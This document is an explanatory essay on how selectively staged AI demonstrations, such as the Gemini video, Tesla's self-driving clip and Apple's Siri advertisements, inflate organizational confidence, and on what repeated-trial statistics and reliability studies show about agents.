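# Why impressive demonstrations inflate organizational confidence in AI systems

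## Demonstrations, reliability and organizational confidence

A demonstration shows an AI system at work on inputs and under conditions that the presenters have largely chosen. Organizations watch demonstrations before they buy, and a good one can persuade them to spend money, change staffing plans and hand decisions over to the system.

Suppose a vendor demonstrates a customer-support agent at a company's board meeting. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as writing text. The presenter types in three requests, about a late parcel, a double charge and a change of address, and the agent resolves each one without error in under a minute. What does the board now know about the agent?

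A board that watches an agent resolve three customer requests in a demonstration knows that the agent can resolve those requests, in that wording, with that copy of the customer database. It does not know how many other requests the presenter tried beforehand, or what the agent does with a customer who is mistaken about the facts or wants two things at once. But the board is deciding about the next hundred thousand requests, so the directors will be predicting how the agent will perform on them, even if nobody says so. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is for prediction, because calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably on future cases.

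### Demonstration, benchmark, pilot, rollout

People see AI systems work in four main settings, which differ in who picks the inputs, how many inputs there are and how serious the consequences of an error are.

| Setting | Who picks the inputs | How many | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Mostly the presenter | A handful | Embarrassment, perhaps a lost sale |
| Benchmark | The researchers who built the test | Dozens to thousands | A lower score |
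| Pilot | The organization, within limits it sets | Usually hundreds or more | Staff time and a few annoyed customers |
| Rollout | Customers, employees and chance | Everything that arrives | Whatever harm the error does |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A pilot is a limited trial inside an organization before general use. A rollout puts the system into regular use, where its errors have consequences.

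The choice of inputs matters more than it appears to the audience. Suman Debnath of the AI infrastructure company Crusoe gives an example in an interview by Chaney (2026), *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*. In a demonstration, the user asks for a meeting at 3 p.m. A real user asks for a meeting next week, but not on Tuesday. A slide would describe both tasks as "schedules meetings", although the second requires the agent to work out time zones and several people's calendars.

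In a benchmark, someone other than the presenter chooses the tasks, but there may be fewer of them than an outsider would guess. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two well-known benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, but only 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A score on 26 tasks is still far better evidence than three requests in a boardroom. But as Burden points out, one can learn little about a system from a score of 80% without knowing how hard the tasks were, and a test that works in the laboratory may not carry over to deployment.

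Demonstrations and pilots can overlap. A pilot that uses the cleanest data and the most enthusiastic employees, with a vendor's engineer there to help, is a long demonstration.

### Capability and reliability

A capability is something a system can do at least sometimes. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds across repeated runs, varied inputs and ordinary working conditions. Demonstrations are useful because one genuine success is enough to prove a capability.

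A system's capability and reliability can differ widely. If an agent resolves a certain request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, but the probability that it succeeds all five times is 0.8⁵, about 33%. The answer to "can it do this?" is therefore very different from the answer to "will it do this every time?" A pocket calculator, by contrast, has few capabilities but is almost perfectly reliable.

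Reliability also covers more than average performance. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare an agent with a coworker. A reliable coworker gets the same thing right from one day to the next, copes with poor conditions, admits when they are unsure and makes mistakes that others can fix. The researchers measured only small gains in reliability over two years in which accuracy rose quickly.

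How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether it works alone or assists a person who checks its output before anything happens. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

### Confidence as commitment

Organizational confidence is the money, staffing and authority that an organization commits to a system. The definition uses commitments rather than opinions because board members can disagree with one another, and they can express enthusiasm in a meeting without committing anything. Budgets, headcounts and system permissions also leave records.

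The typical firm has so far been cautious about spending on AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly in the United States, near the end of 2025. Median planned AI spending for 2026 was $12,500 at firms with fewer than 500 workers and $300,000 at larger ones. Most of the spending went on subscriptions, services and training, and a firm that can cancel its subscription next year has committed little money.

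Staffing cuts are harder to undo. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, report from another survey of executives that companies are cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. Almost by definition, these companies' confidence in AI exceeds its current performance. The scale looks modest, though, since the financial executives expected AI to lower total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

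Authority may be the most telling of the three, since it determines whether anyone sees an error before it does damage. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat that asked whether organizations let agents change live software on the strength of automated tests alone, with no human review. Among respondents whose organizations run autonomous agents, 75% said in July 2026 that they allowed this for some changes or were building towards it, and 56% said so in August. The surveys used separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, with only 140 people in August, and such a large change in one month is a reason to distrust both numbers a little. Still, the share also fell among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%.

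An organization's commitments are an imperfect guide to its beliefs. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, with other factors in between. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, a bank convinced that its AI agent works may keep a person in charge because a regulator insists, and a retailer with private doubts may buy an agent because its competitors did.

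### Overconfidence and calibration

Psychologists use "overconfidence" in several senses. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate overestimating one's actual performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. For an organization judging an AI system, the useful sense is overestimation of performance, applied to the system:

overconfidence = believed success rate − actual success rate, on the work assigned

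Suppose the directors leave the demonstration believing that the agent will resolve 95% of customer requests, but the true figure is 80%. They are overconfident by 15 percentage points. If 10,000 requests arrive each month, they will have planned for 500 failures and will get 2,000.

Whether a board is overconfident about AI depends on the work assigned, so the question can't be answered until someone specifies the job. If the same agent handled only changes of address, where it succeeds 98% of the time, the same belief of 95% would be three points too low.

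Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. Researchers measure it by comparing many stated probabilities with outcomes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, and people generally overestimated their accuracy on these questions. Longer explanations raised confidence further without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The models tested are now old, so the size of the gap is only a historical result, but a board could still use the method to check its own confidence.

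Few boards state how reliable they expect an AI agent to be, but their commitments often imply a figure. Suppose each request that the agent resolves correctly saves $6 and each uncaught error costs $54. Letting it act without review pays only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, because at 90% the savings (0.9 × $6) just cover the losses (0.1 × $54). A company that removes the reviewer to save money is acting as though it believes the success rate is above 90%, regardless of what its executives say in interviews.

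A small misjudgment of an AI system's reliability can have a large effect near the threshold where delegating becomes worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task and delegating it to an AI system. In its worked example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the system 65%. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1 and that the worker would not check the system's output. Delegating then changes the worker's payoff by 14 × (0.65 − 0.75) + 1 = −0.4, so the worker should keep the task. If the worker overestimates the system's success rate by five points, at 70%, the calculation becomes 14 × (0.70 − 0.75) + 1 = +0.3, and the worker switches from no delegation to full delegation.

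In the same model, workers can delegate more than is good for their employer even when their beliefs are perfectly accurate, because the employer bears much of the loss from failure. Heavy reliance alone therefore doesn't show that an organization is overconfident. That conclusion also requires some evidence of what its people believed, or at least of the success rate their decision required.

### From showing to rollout

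A boardroom success could end in a failed rollout by the following route:

1. Presenters select inputs and conditions under which the system does well.
2. Viewers infer that it will do similar-looking work about as well.
3. The inference becomes a shared belief among colleagues who never saw the demonstration, and loses its qualifications on the way.
4. Managers turn the belief into a schedule, with dates, budgets and headcounts.
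5. The rollout happens because the date has arrived, although good evidence of reliability has not.
6. Feedback is weak: news of errors reaches the people who hold the belief slowly or not at all, so the belief survives.

Each link is an empirical claim that could fail. Viewers may discount what they see. A schedule may include a serious trial. An organization may roll a system out but keep its authority narrow, which seems to be common. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes a bank, DBS, where chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help to prepare credit memos and people remain responsible for the final analysis. As Lorica warns, most published accounts of this sort come from vendors or the companies themselves, which have reasons to sound careful. Chaney's article says that nearly 95% of AI pilots never reach production. It gives no source, so the figure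 is weak evidence, but if it were even roughly right, the sequence would usually stop before the rollout.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI systems before deployment reported at least one that had passed internal testing and then caused a failure in front of customers within the past year, so those organizations evidently noticed the failures. However, a survey by Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceive larger productivity gains from AI than their own revenue and employment figures imply. John Graham, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that executives are seeing more of a wish than a realized fact. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue does not yet capture. If so, later revenue would justify some of what now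 looks like overconfidence.

The full chain can matter even if it is uncommon. If each of the five steps after the first followed from the previous one 70% of the time, about one demonstration in six would reach the last step (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Nobody has measured these rates, and the steps are surely not independent in real organizations, but the pattern could still hold even if many pilots were abandoned and many managers were sceptical.

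Demonstrations can inflate confidence without anyone lying. Some companies have staged videos they knew were misleading, but viewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine demonstration. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a friend at Waymo, the self-driving car company, arranged a ride for him around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy "thought it was very close." It took roughly another decade for thousands of cars to be driving themselves, and he still does not consider the job finished. The car was as capable as it appeared, but Karpathy, though an expert, misjudged how far a perfect drive was from a dependable product.

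The boardroom example can happen the same way, without fraud. The presenter picks three common requests because the meeting is short. The directors report what they saw, and the operations manager plans around their report. As a result, the company is about to give its customers an agent that fails one request in five.

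## How demonstrations are designed, selected and staged

Picking three common requests shapes a demonstration only mildly. Presenters often shape it much more, and researchers who have interviewed them or watched them work compare the result to a play.

### Demonstrations as theater

The researcher Wally Smith calls a software demonstration a "theatre of use," an idea he developed in 2009 from interviews with people experienced in presenting software to large organizations. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter borrow the phrase in *Tech | Demo* (2023), a collection of essays on demonstrations. The presenter plays a future user, such as a clerk taking an order, and acts out a working day at a company that already has the software. Theatergoers know that the props are fake, but the audience at a demonstration has to work out which parts are pretend, because the clerk is imaginary and the software is supposed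 to be real.

In a 2004 study that drew on interviews with presenters and audiences, Smith identified several ways demonstrations misrepresent use. Presenters simulate or exaggerate functions, and they follow a route through the software that happens to go well. They also manipulate their own credibility. For example, a presenter might pose as a beginner after weeks of practice.

Wagner and Capucciati (1996), two designers at SunSoft, the software arm of Sun Microsystems, explain in *Demo or Die* how their team built a demonstration of NEO, a technology for assembling business software from reusable parts. The schedule followed marketing events, above all the product announcement. The team turned customers' war stories into a script about a retail chain, Good Buys, that needs to add a sales promotion to its ordering system. A real user would probably have added the promotion with a complicated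 development tool, so the designers replaced the tool with a simple dialog box that looked realistic. They used what they call "fakery" when time was short or when the unfinished software was slow or lacked a function. They did no formal usability testing because the demonstration was not a product.

In the second version, the script had the presenter try to order a promotional item before connecting the new part, so that the order would fail. The presenter then connected the part and continued. The failure was planned to make the audience notice the change and was not a sign of candor.

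Wagner and Capucciati wanted to avoid giving a false impression of what the future product could do, but they write that they knew "reality would not be as important as perception." Technical viewers needed to see every step before they believed the demonstration, while analysts found the same steps far too detailed, so demonstrations are simplified partly because some of the audience wants them to be.

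The sociologist Claude Rosental studied demonstrations from the audience's side. In an essay for the collection by Eckel and colleagues, he describes a one-day summit in Jerusalem in 2020 with more than 23,000 registered participants, where an investment firm promoted startups it had selected. At a session billed as "No Pitches, just Wow," one startup presented a Wi-Fi box that works as a radar and detects when an elderly person falls. In a demonstration lasting about three minutes, a young actor playing John, aged 80, sat down on a sofa to watch television, got up to go to the bathroom and fell. The system sent an alert to his son's phone and called an ambulance, which the founder canceled after checking that John was all right.

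A family or a care home would also want to know how often the box calls an ambulance by mistake, for example when a dog jumps off the sofa. A three-minute demonstration with one actor gave it no chance to raise a false alarm. The demonstration was also the result of several rounds of selection. The firm had picked the startups, the organizers had looked for the most eye-popping technologies, and the startup had chosen which features to present. Choices like these produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people pick cases for how they turned out.

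Rosental argues that demonstrations are a form of exchange as well as proof. Founders use them to meet investors, journalists get a lively story, and politicians associate themselves with progress. Few of these people need the system to be reliable during the demonstration. Research groups have similar incentives. *Shifting in and out of context*, an ethnography of a government-funded project on automated video surveillance, found that the researchers used theatrical practices to make their work look applicable to the institution that paid for it.

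### A ladder of intervention

Presenters can intervene in a demonstration in many ways. The table lists seven of them, roughly from mild to severe.

| What the presenters do | What the viewer cannot see |
|---|---|
| Choose familiar inputs | How the system copes with unusual or unclear requests |
| Rehearse the prompts (the instructions given to the model) | How many other wordings failed |
| Film retakes | How often the system fails at the same task |
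| Edit the recording | Delays, mistakes, hints and the form in which inputs reached the system |
| Build tailored software around the model | How the model would do in the buyer's own setup |
| Hide a human operator | What the machine would have done alone |
| Show features that do not yet work | Whether there is anything to buy |

Demonstrations that rely on rehearsals and retakes show real successes but hide the failures. Even a system that usually fails will probably produce one clean take if the crew keeps filming. Using a hidden operator or a mock-up is more misleading, because the performance then doesn't even prove that the system can do the task.

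Tailored software is harder to classify. It might fetch the right documents for the model, retry failed steps or check answers before anyone sees them, and it can make a large difference, as it did when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Such software is fine if the customer gets it too, but if the vendor's engineers wrote it for one meeting, the board has watched a better system than the one it would be buying. Most of the help listed in the table can be judged the same way, by whether it will still be there in ordinary use.

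### Gemini, Tesla and Siri

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini." Its makers had used "still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text," a Google spokesperson said in a statement reported by Android Authority. But the video appeared to show the model watching a person draw, gesture and perform tricks, and answering aloud in real time.

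Google published many of the details itself in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog that gives prompts like those behind the video. Gemini described a photograph of a fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognized rock, paper, scissors only when shown all three hand positions together, with a typed hint that this was a game. For a trick with a ball under three cups, the team typed in the rules, invented a format for recording the ball's position and supplied two worked examples. Chen adds that the model sometimes made mistakes when the person swapped two empty cups.

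Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a Fortune conference (2023): "All the prompts and the model responses are real." That may well be true, in which case Gemini could answer those prompts, but viewers were mistaken about what the prompts were. TechCrunch, quoted in *Faking the demo*, concluded that the video misled people about the model's speed, its accuracy and the basic way people interact with it. A company that wanted a system to watch a live camera and talk to customers would have learned very little from a demonstration in which the model read typed hints about still photographs.

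In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through Californian streets, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car drove itself with "no human input at all." Ashok Elluswamy, who by then directed Tesla's Autopilot software, gave a different account under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, he said that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand and that drivers had taken control during test runs. A test car had also crashed into a fence while trying to park itself.

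Elluswamy was a software engineer on the Autopilot team when Tesla recorded the video, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. He testified that the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system," rather than what customers could get in 2016. The video would have been reasonable as a statement of a goal, but its caption was in the present tense, and viewers had no way to learn about the map, the interventions or the fence.

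Apple promoted Siri features that were not ready. It presented a more personal version of the voice assistant at its developer conference in June 2024, then advertised it with the iPhone 16 that September. In March 2025 Apple delayed the features, saying they would arrive "in the coming year," The Next Web reports. It also withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

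Buyers sued Apple, alleging that it had promoted AI features that did not yet exist (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and that this had misled them into paying more for their phones (The Daily Record, *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M*, 2026). Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million. The settlement did not require Apple to admit fault, and the company still had not shipped the new Siri (Engadget, *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri*).

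The matter was still open in late 2026. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July, according to MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026), and the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) puts the final approval hearing in February 2027. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reports that, as of November 21, buyers had one more month to submit claims and lawyers expected them to receive at least $61 per eligible iPhone. South Korea's National Pension Service leads a separate suit alleging that the delays cost shareholders billions, which Apple has asked the court to dismiss, according to AppleInsider.

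The settlement did not establish how much of the new Siri worked in June 2024, so Apple belongs at the severe end of the ladder only if the plaintiffs' account is correct. Nobody disputes that customers paid for their phones before they could try the features.

### Robots and their operators

Remote operation, in which a person steers a robot from elsewhere, is a normal part of building robots and is especially hard to spot on film. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot to pour the same cup of coffee in order to train it. A clip of this training might look just like a clip of a robot that had learned to pour coffee on its own.

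Honda removed the doubt about whether a person was controlling its robot by making the operator part of the product. In October 2026, it gave a live demonstration at CEATEC, a Japanese technology fair, of an "avatar robot" meant to let people do hands-on work remotely with some help from AI (Ubergizmo, *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026*, 2026). Viewers who know a person is steering can assess the robot's hands and the quality of the connection, and will not credit the machine with the person's judgment.

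Many robot makers do not make clear whether the robot in a video is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on October 28, 2026 for any statement that it was. Three had such a statement, all from the company Figure. One had a partial label, five had none, and the last had no captions to check. None stated that a person was controlling the robot.

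The Chinese company Unitree labeled a September post "Fully Autonomous" but later launched its newest robot without that label, in an X post that received 14.7 million impressions. If a company advertises autonomy when it has it, a viewer can reasonably treat a missing label as weak evidence of remote operation.

### In defense of staging

Some demonstrations are obviously staged. Gizmodo recalls a man in a hard hat who pretended to misuse construction equipment on stage so that Microsoft's AI could identify the danger. The writer doubted that anyone thought the act was real. Live demonstrations can also fail for reasons unrelated to the product. ITBusiness.ca describes a Bill Gates presentation that went wrong in front of several hundred IT professionals because of a data line that had worked in rehearsal. A columnist advised companies to fake the risky demonstrations.

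A demonstration can also present a goal honestly, and sometimes the goal is met. When Steve Jobs introduced the first iPhone in 2007, Apple had hard-coded the signal bars because the real signal was too unreliable, according to *The Problem with Product Demos*. The phone went on sale that summer and worked. A commentator at Six Pixels cites the iPhone to argue that staged demonstrations attract investment and speed up innovation, and that the market ultimately judges a product after it launches.

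This is a fair defense of Jobs, but the iPhone is easy to remember because Apple went on to deliver it. Gizmodo's own counterexample is Google's first video for Google Glass, computerized spectacles that never came close to doing what the video showed. How a product fares in the market also becomes clear too late to help people who have already paid, like the iPhone 16 buyers, or a company that has signed a three-year contract after a good meeting.

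An experienced buyer may assume that every demonstration involves some staging but still not know whether to subtract five percentage points or fifty from the apparent success rate. A buyer who discounts all demonstrations equally will be unfair to honest vendors and too generous to those who use a hidden human operator.

### Disclosure that a viewer can use

To judge how far to discount a demonstration, a viewer needs to know what the presenters did and how much difference it made. Google's video carried a notice on YouTube that the makers had reduced the delays and shortened the model's outputs. The notice gave no figures, so viewers could not tell how long the replies had taken. It also did not mention the still images and typed prompts, which mattered more. Chen's post explained both, but viewers had to leave the video to read it.

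Tesla could have given viewers most of the context they needed in two sentences on the screen, saying that the team had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had to take over in test runs. A lawyer for the family in the crash case told Reuters that showing the video without any disclaimer was "obviously misleading".

In the boardroom, the vendor of the customer-support agent could put a useful disclosure on one slide:

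*We tried 40 requests and are showing you three. The agent resolved 31 of the 40. We ran each request once, at the speed you will see, and nobody helped. This is the version you would buy.*

The directors could then start from 31 out of 40, or about 78%, instead of three out of three. They should probably go lower still, because the vendor also chose the 40.

The directors could also choose some of the inputs themselves. According to *DemoPhobia*, an essay on rigged software, a fake looks great as long as nobody tries to touch the system, run real problems on it or ask it unexpected questions. A director could type in last week's most confusing customer complaint. The vendor will not have rehearsed it, though one request is little evidence of reliability.

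## How much a successful demonstration can prove about reliability

If a director types in an unrehearsed request and the agent resolves it, the board has learned something about the agent, but not much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, lets the directors calculate how much. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

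The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

### Successes with and without retries

Suppose the customer-support agent is either strong, resolving 99% of requests, or weak, resolving 70%. Before the demonstration, the directors think there is a 30% chance that it is strong, so their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The agent then resolves a director's request at the first attempt. A strong agent is 1.41 times as likely to do this as a weak one (a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.70), so the odds rise to 0.61, a probability of about 38%. The increase is only eight percentage points because a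 weak agent would usually have succeeded too.

Suppose the vendor tried up to five times in private and showed the board a success. The board then learns only that the agent succeeded at least once in five attempts. A strong agent would almost certainly do that, and a weak one would with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The likelihood ratio is 1.002, so the directors should keep their estimate at about 30%.

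Ten successes in a row with no retries are much better evidence. A strong agent manages ten in a row 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a weak one less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The table compares these cases with a few others.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is strong |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 30% |
| One success, no retries | 1.41 | 38% |
| Best of two attempts | 1.10 | 32% |
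| Best of five attempts | 1.002 | 30% |
| Ten successes, no retries | 32 | 93% |
| Nine successes and one failure | 0.75 | 24% |
| One failure | 0.03 | 1.4% |

Failures are far more informative than successes in this example, because a weak agent fails thirty times as often as a strong one. Nine successes and one failure should leave the directors slightly less confident than they were before the meeting, although most people would call nine out of ten a good result. This assumes that the agent caused the failure, rather than something like a dropped internet connection.

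The results also depend on the board's initial confidence that it has the stronger agent and, even more, on the weaker agent's assumed success rate. If the board began at 10% instead of 30%, ten clean successes would bring it to 78%, not 93%. If the weaker agent resolved 95% of requests instead of 70%, ten successes would take the board from 30% to only 39%, and it would need about 84 in a row for evidence as strong as ten provided before. A short demonstration can therefore help rule out a poor agent, but it is of little use for distinguishing a good agent from a very good one.

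Success on a difficult request is stronger evidence of reliability than success on an ordinary one. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on last week's most confusing complaint 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the agent is strong from 30% to 56%, more than three successes on ordinary requests would.

Similar requests provide less evidence of reliability than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten requests about late parcels may be nearly the same request ten times. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of requests and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For ten requests with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.8, so the board has learned about as much as it would from two unrelated requests.

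### When one success is strong evidence

A single success can be very strong evidence that a system can do something at all. Suppose the directors see only a 5% chance that any agent could merge the customer databases of two companies overnight. Suppose also that an agent with this ability succeeds half the time, while one without it produces a correct merger by luck once in a thousand attempts. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, which should raise the directors' estimate from 5% to 96%.

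Retries barely weaken this conclusion. If the vendor shows the best of five attempts, the directors should still put the probability at 91%, because an incapable system has only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Fakery is a bigger problem. If an incapable system has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed because a hidden person did the work, the likelihood ratio falls from 500 to 10 and the probability reaches only 34%.

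Mathematics is the clearest case, since anyone with the training can check a proof. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. A correct proof establishes a theorem no matter how many attempts failed before it, but the number of failures would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the model to prove new theorems regularly.

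### What a clean run rules out

The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If a system works one time in ten, a film crew that records 29 takes has a 95% chance of capturing at least one success. If the system works one time in a hundred, the crew needs 299 takes for the same chance, which is tedious but possible.

The same reasoning can put a limit on the failure rate. If a system fails a fraction f of the time, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives:

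95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a run of trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the rate above which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. For a boardroom demonstration with three successful requests, the bound is 63%. It falls to 26% after ten trials without a failure, 9.5% after 30 and 3% after 100, and drops below 1% after 299. For more than about 30 trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a close approximation.

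The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible, not an estimate of the likely rate. After ten trials without a failure it is 26%, so a company that needs a rate below 2% does not yet have good reason to think the system meets that requirement. The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the real work and that nobody has left out any failures. For three requests that a presenter chose, even the formula's bound of 63% is too low.

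### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Demonstrations tend to be short, but real tasks can have many steps. If a task has k steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability pᵏ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right will complete a five-step demonstration 77% of the time and a 20-step job 36% of the time. To complete the 20-step job 95% of the time, it would have to get 99.7% of steps right.

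This model is too pessimistic about agents that notice their own mistakes. If the agent fixes half of them, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes the 20-step job 60% of the time. Human checks have the same effect. Without any checks, a chain of 75 agents, each right 99% of the time, would finish without an error only 47% of the time. The bank DBS uses chains about that long for credit memos, so it has good reason to keep people responsible for the final analysis.

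AI researchers use two similarly named measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an inconsistent system, pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows, so a presenter can make the system look better by allowing more attempts.

Even a very capable model can solve far more tasks at least once in several attempts than it solves every time. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in a benchmark called SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. If attempts at each task are independent, these figures imply that it would solve between about 61% and 74% of the tasks in all four attempts.

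Pass@k is the right measure when results are easy to check and failures do no harm. A programmer whose tests catch every bad attempt can let an agent try four times and keep the version that works. Pass^k is better for refunds, because four customers with the same problem should all get the right amount, and the company can't discard wrong answers as the programmer can.

### Choosing the best of several vendors

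Buyers can create a selection effect on their own by choosing the agent with the highest score. Suppose a board tests five agents on 16 requests each, and every agent resolves 80% of requests in the long run. Chance alone will spread the scores around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 16) = 0.10. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score will therefore be about 92% on average, although the chosen agent still resolves only 80% of requests.

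The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Each vendor's score is a fair estimate of its agent's performance, but the winning score tends to be too high because the board picked it for being high. If the vendors are equally good, the winning score overstates performance by an average of about 6 points with two vendors, 12 with five and 15 with ten, so a board that compares more vendors should expect to be more disappointed.

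The board should usually still buy the agent with the highest score, because when vendors really do differ, that agent is the best available guess at the best one. But it should not expect the agent to match that score in use. It can correct for this by moving its estimate towards the average. If chance and real differences between agents each vary the scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, about half of the winner's lead is luck, and a board that sees 92% against an average of 80% should plan for 86%.

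### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

The calculations above used invented success rates. Rabanser and colleagues measured real ones for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA (general-assistant tasks) and τ-bench (airline customer service), and ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded each task in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They then used a language model to check the records for rule violations.

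This produced twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar actions and similar cost on every run | Little |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when tools fail, formats change or the wording changes | Most models cope well with faults and formats; rewording still causes trouble for many |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration) and is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination) | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
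| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

Overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years but barely rose on GAIA. The researchers suggest that agents may handle τ-bench more consistently because it is more structured, with a fixed set of tools and a simulated database, while GAIA tasks require agents to use the open web.

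Their measure of outcome consistency separates agents that have the same average success rate. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Two agents could both average 60%, one by solving the same 60% of tasks every time and the other by solving every task three times in five. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do. The second could fail on any task, even though it would probably succeed on any single request in a demonstration.

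A related problem is poor discrimination, where an agent's confidence doesn't separate its successes from its failures. Its confidence may average 80%, matching its success rate, without being any lower on the tasks it gets wrong. A manager then cannot use it to pick out the doubtful cases and send them to a person. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

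Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways available to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. If that is right, a vendor that upgrades to a larger, more capable model could give a more impressive demonstration even though its product's results have become less consistent.

The study may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use, because the researchers switched off a setting that makes models' outputs more random. But they used only one piece of supporting software for each benchmark, and better software might have made the agents more reliable. All 15 models are older than the current leaders, so the study is better evidence about the direction of progress than about what a company could buy in December 2026.

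### Current models on real work

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models by trying to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, so the results include no retries, but they also don't measure consistency.

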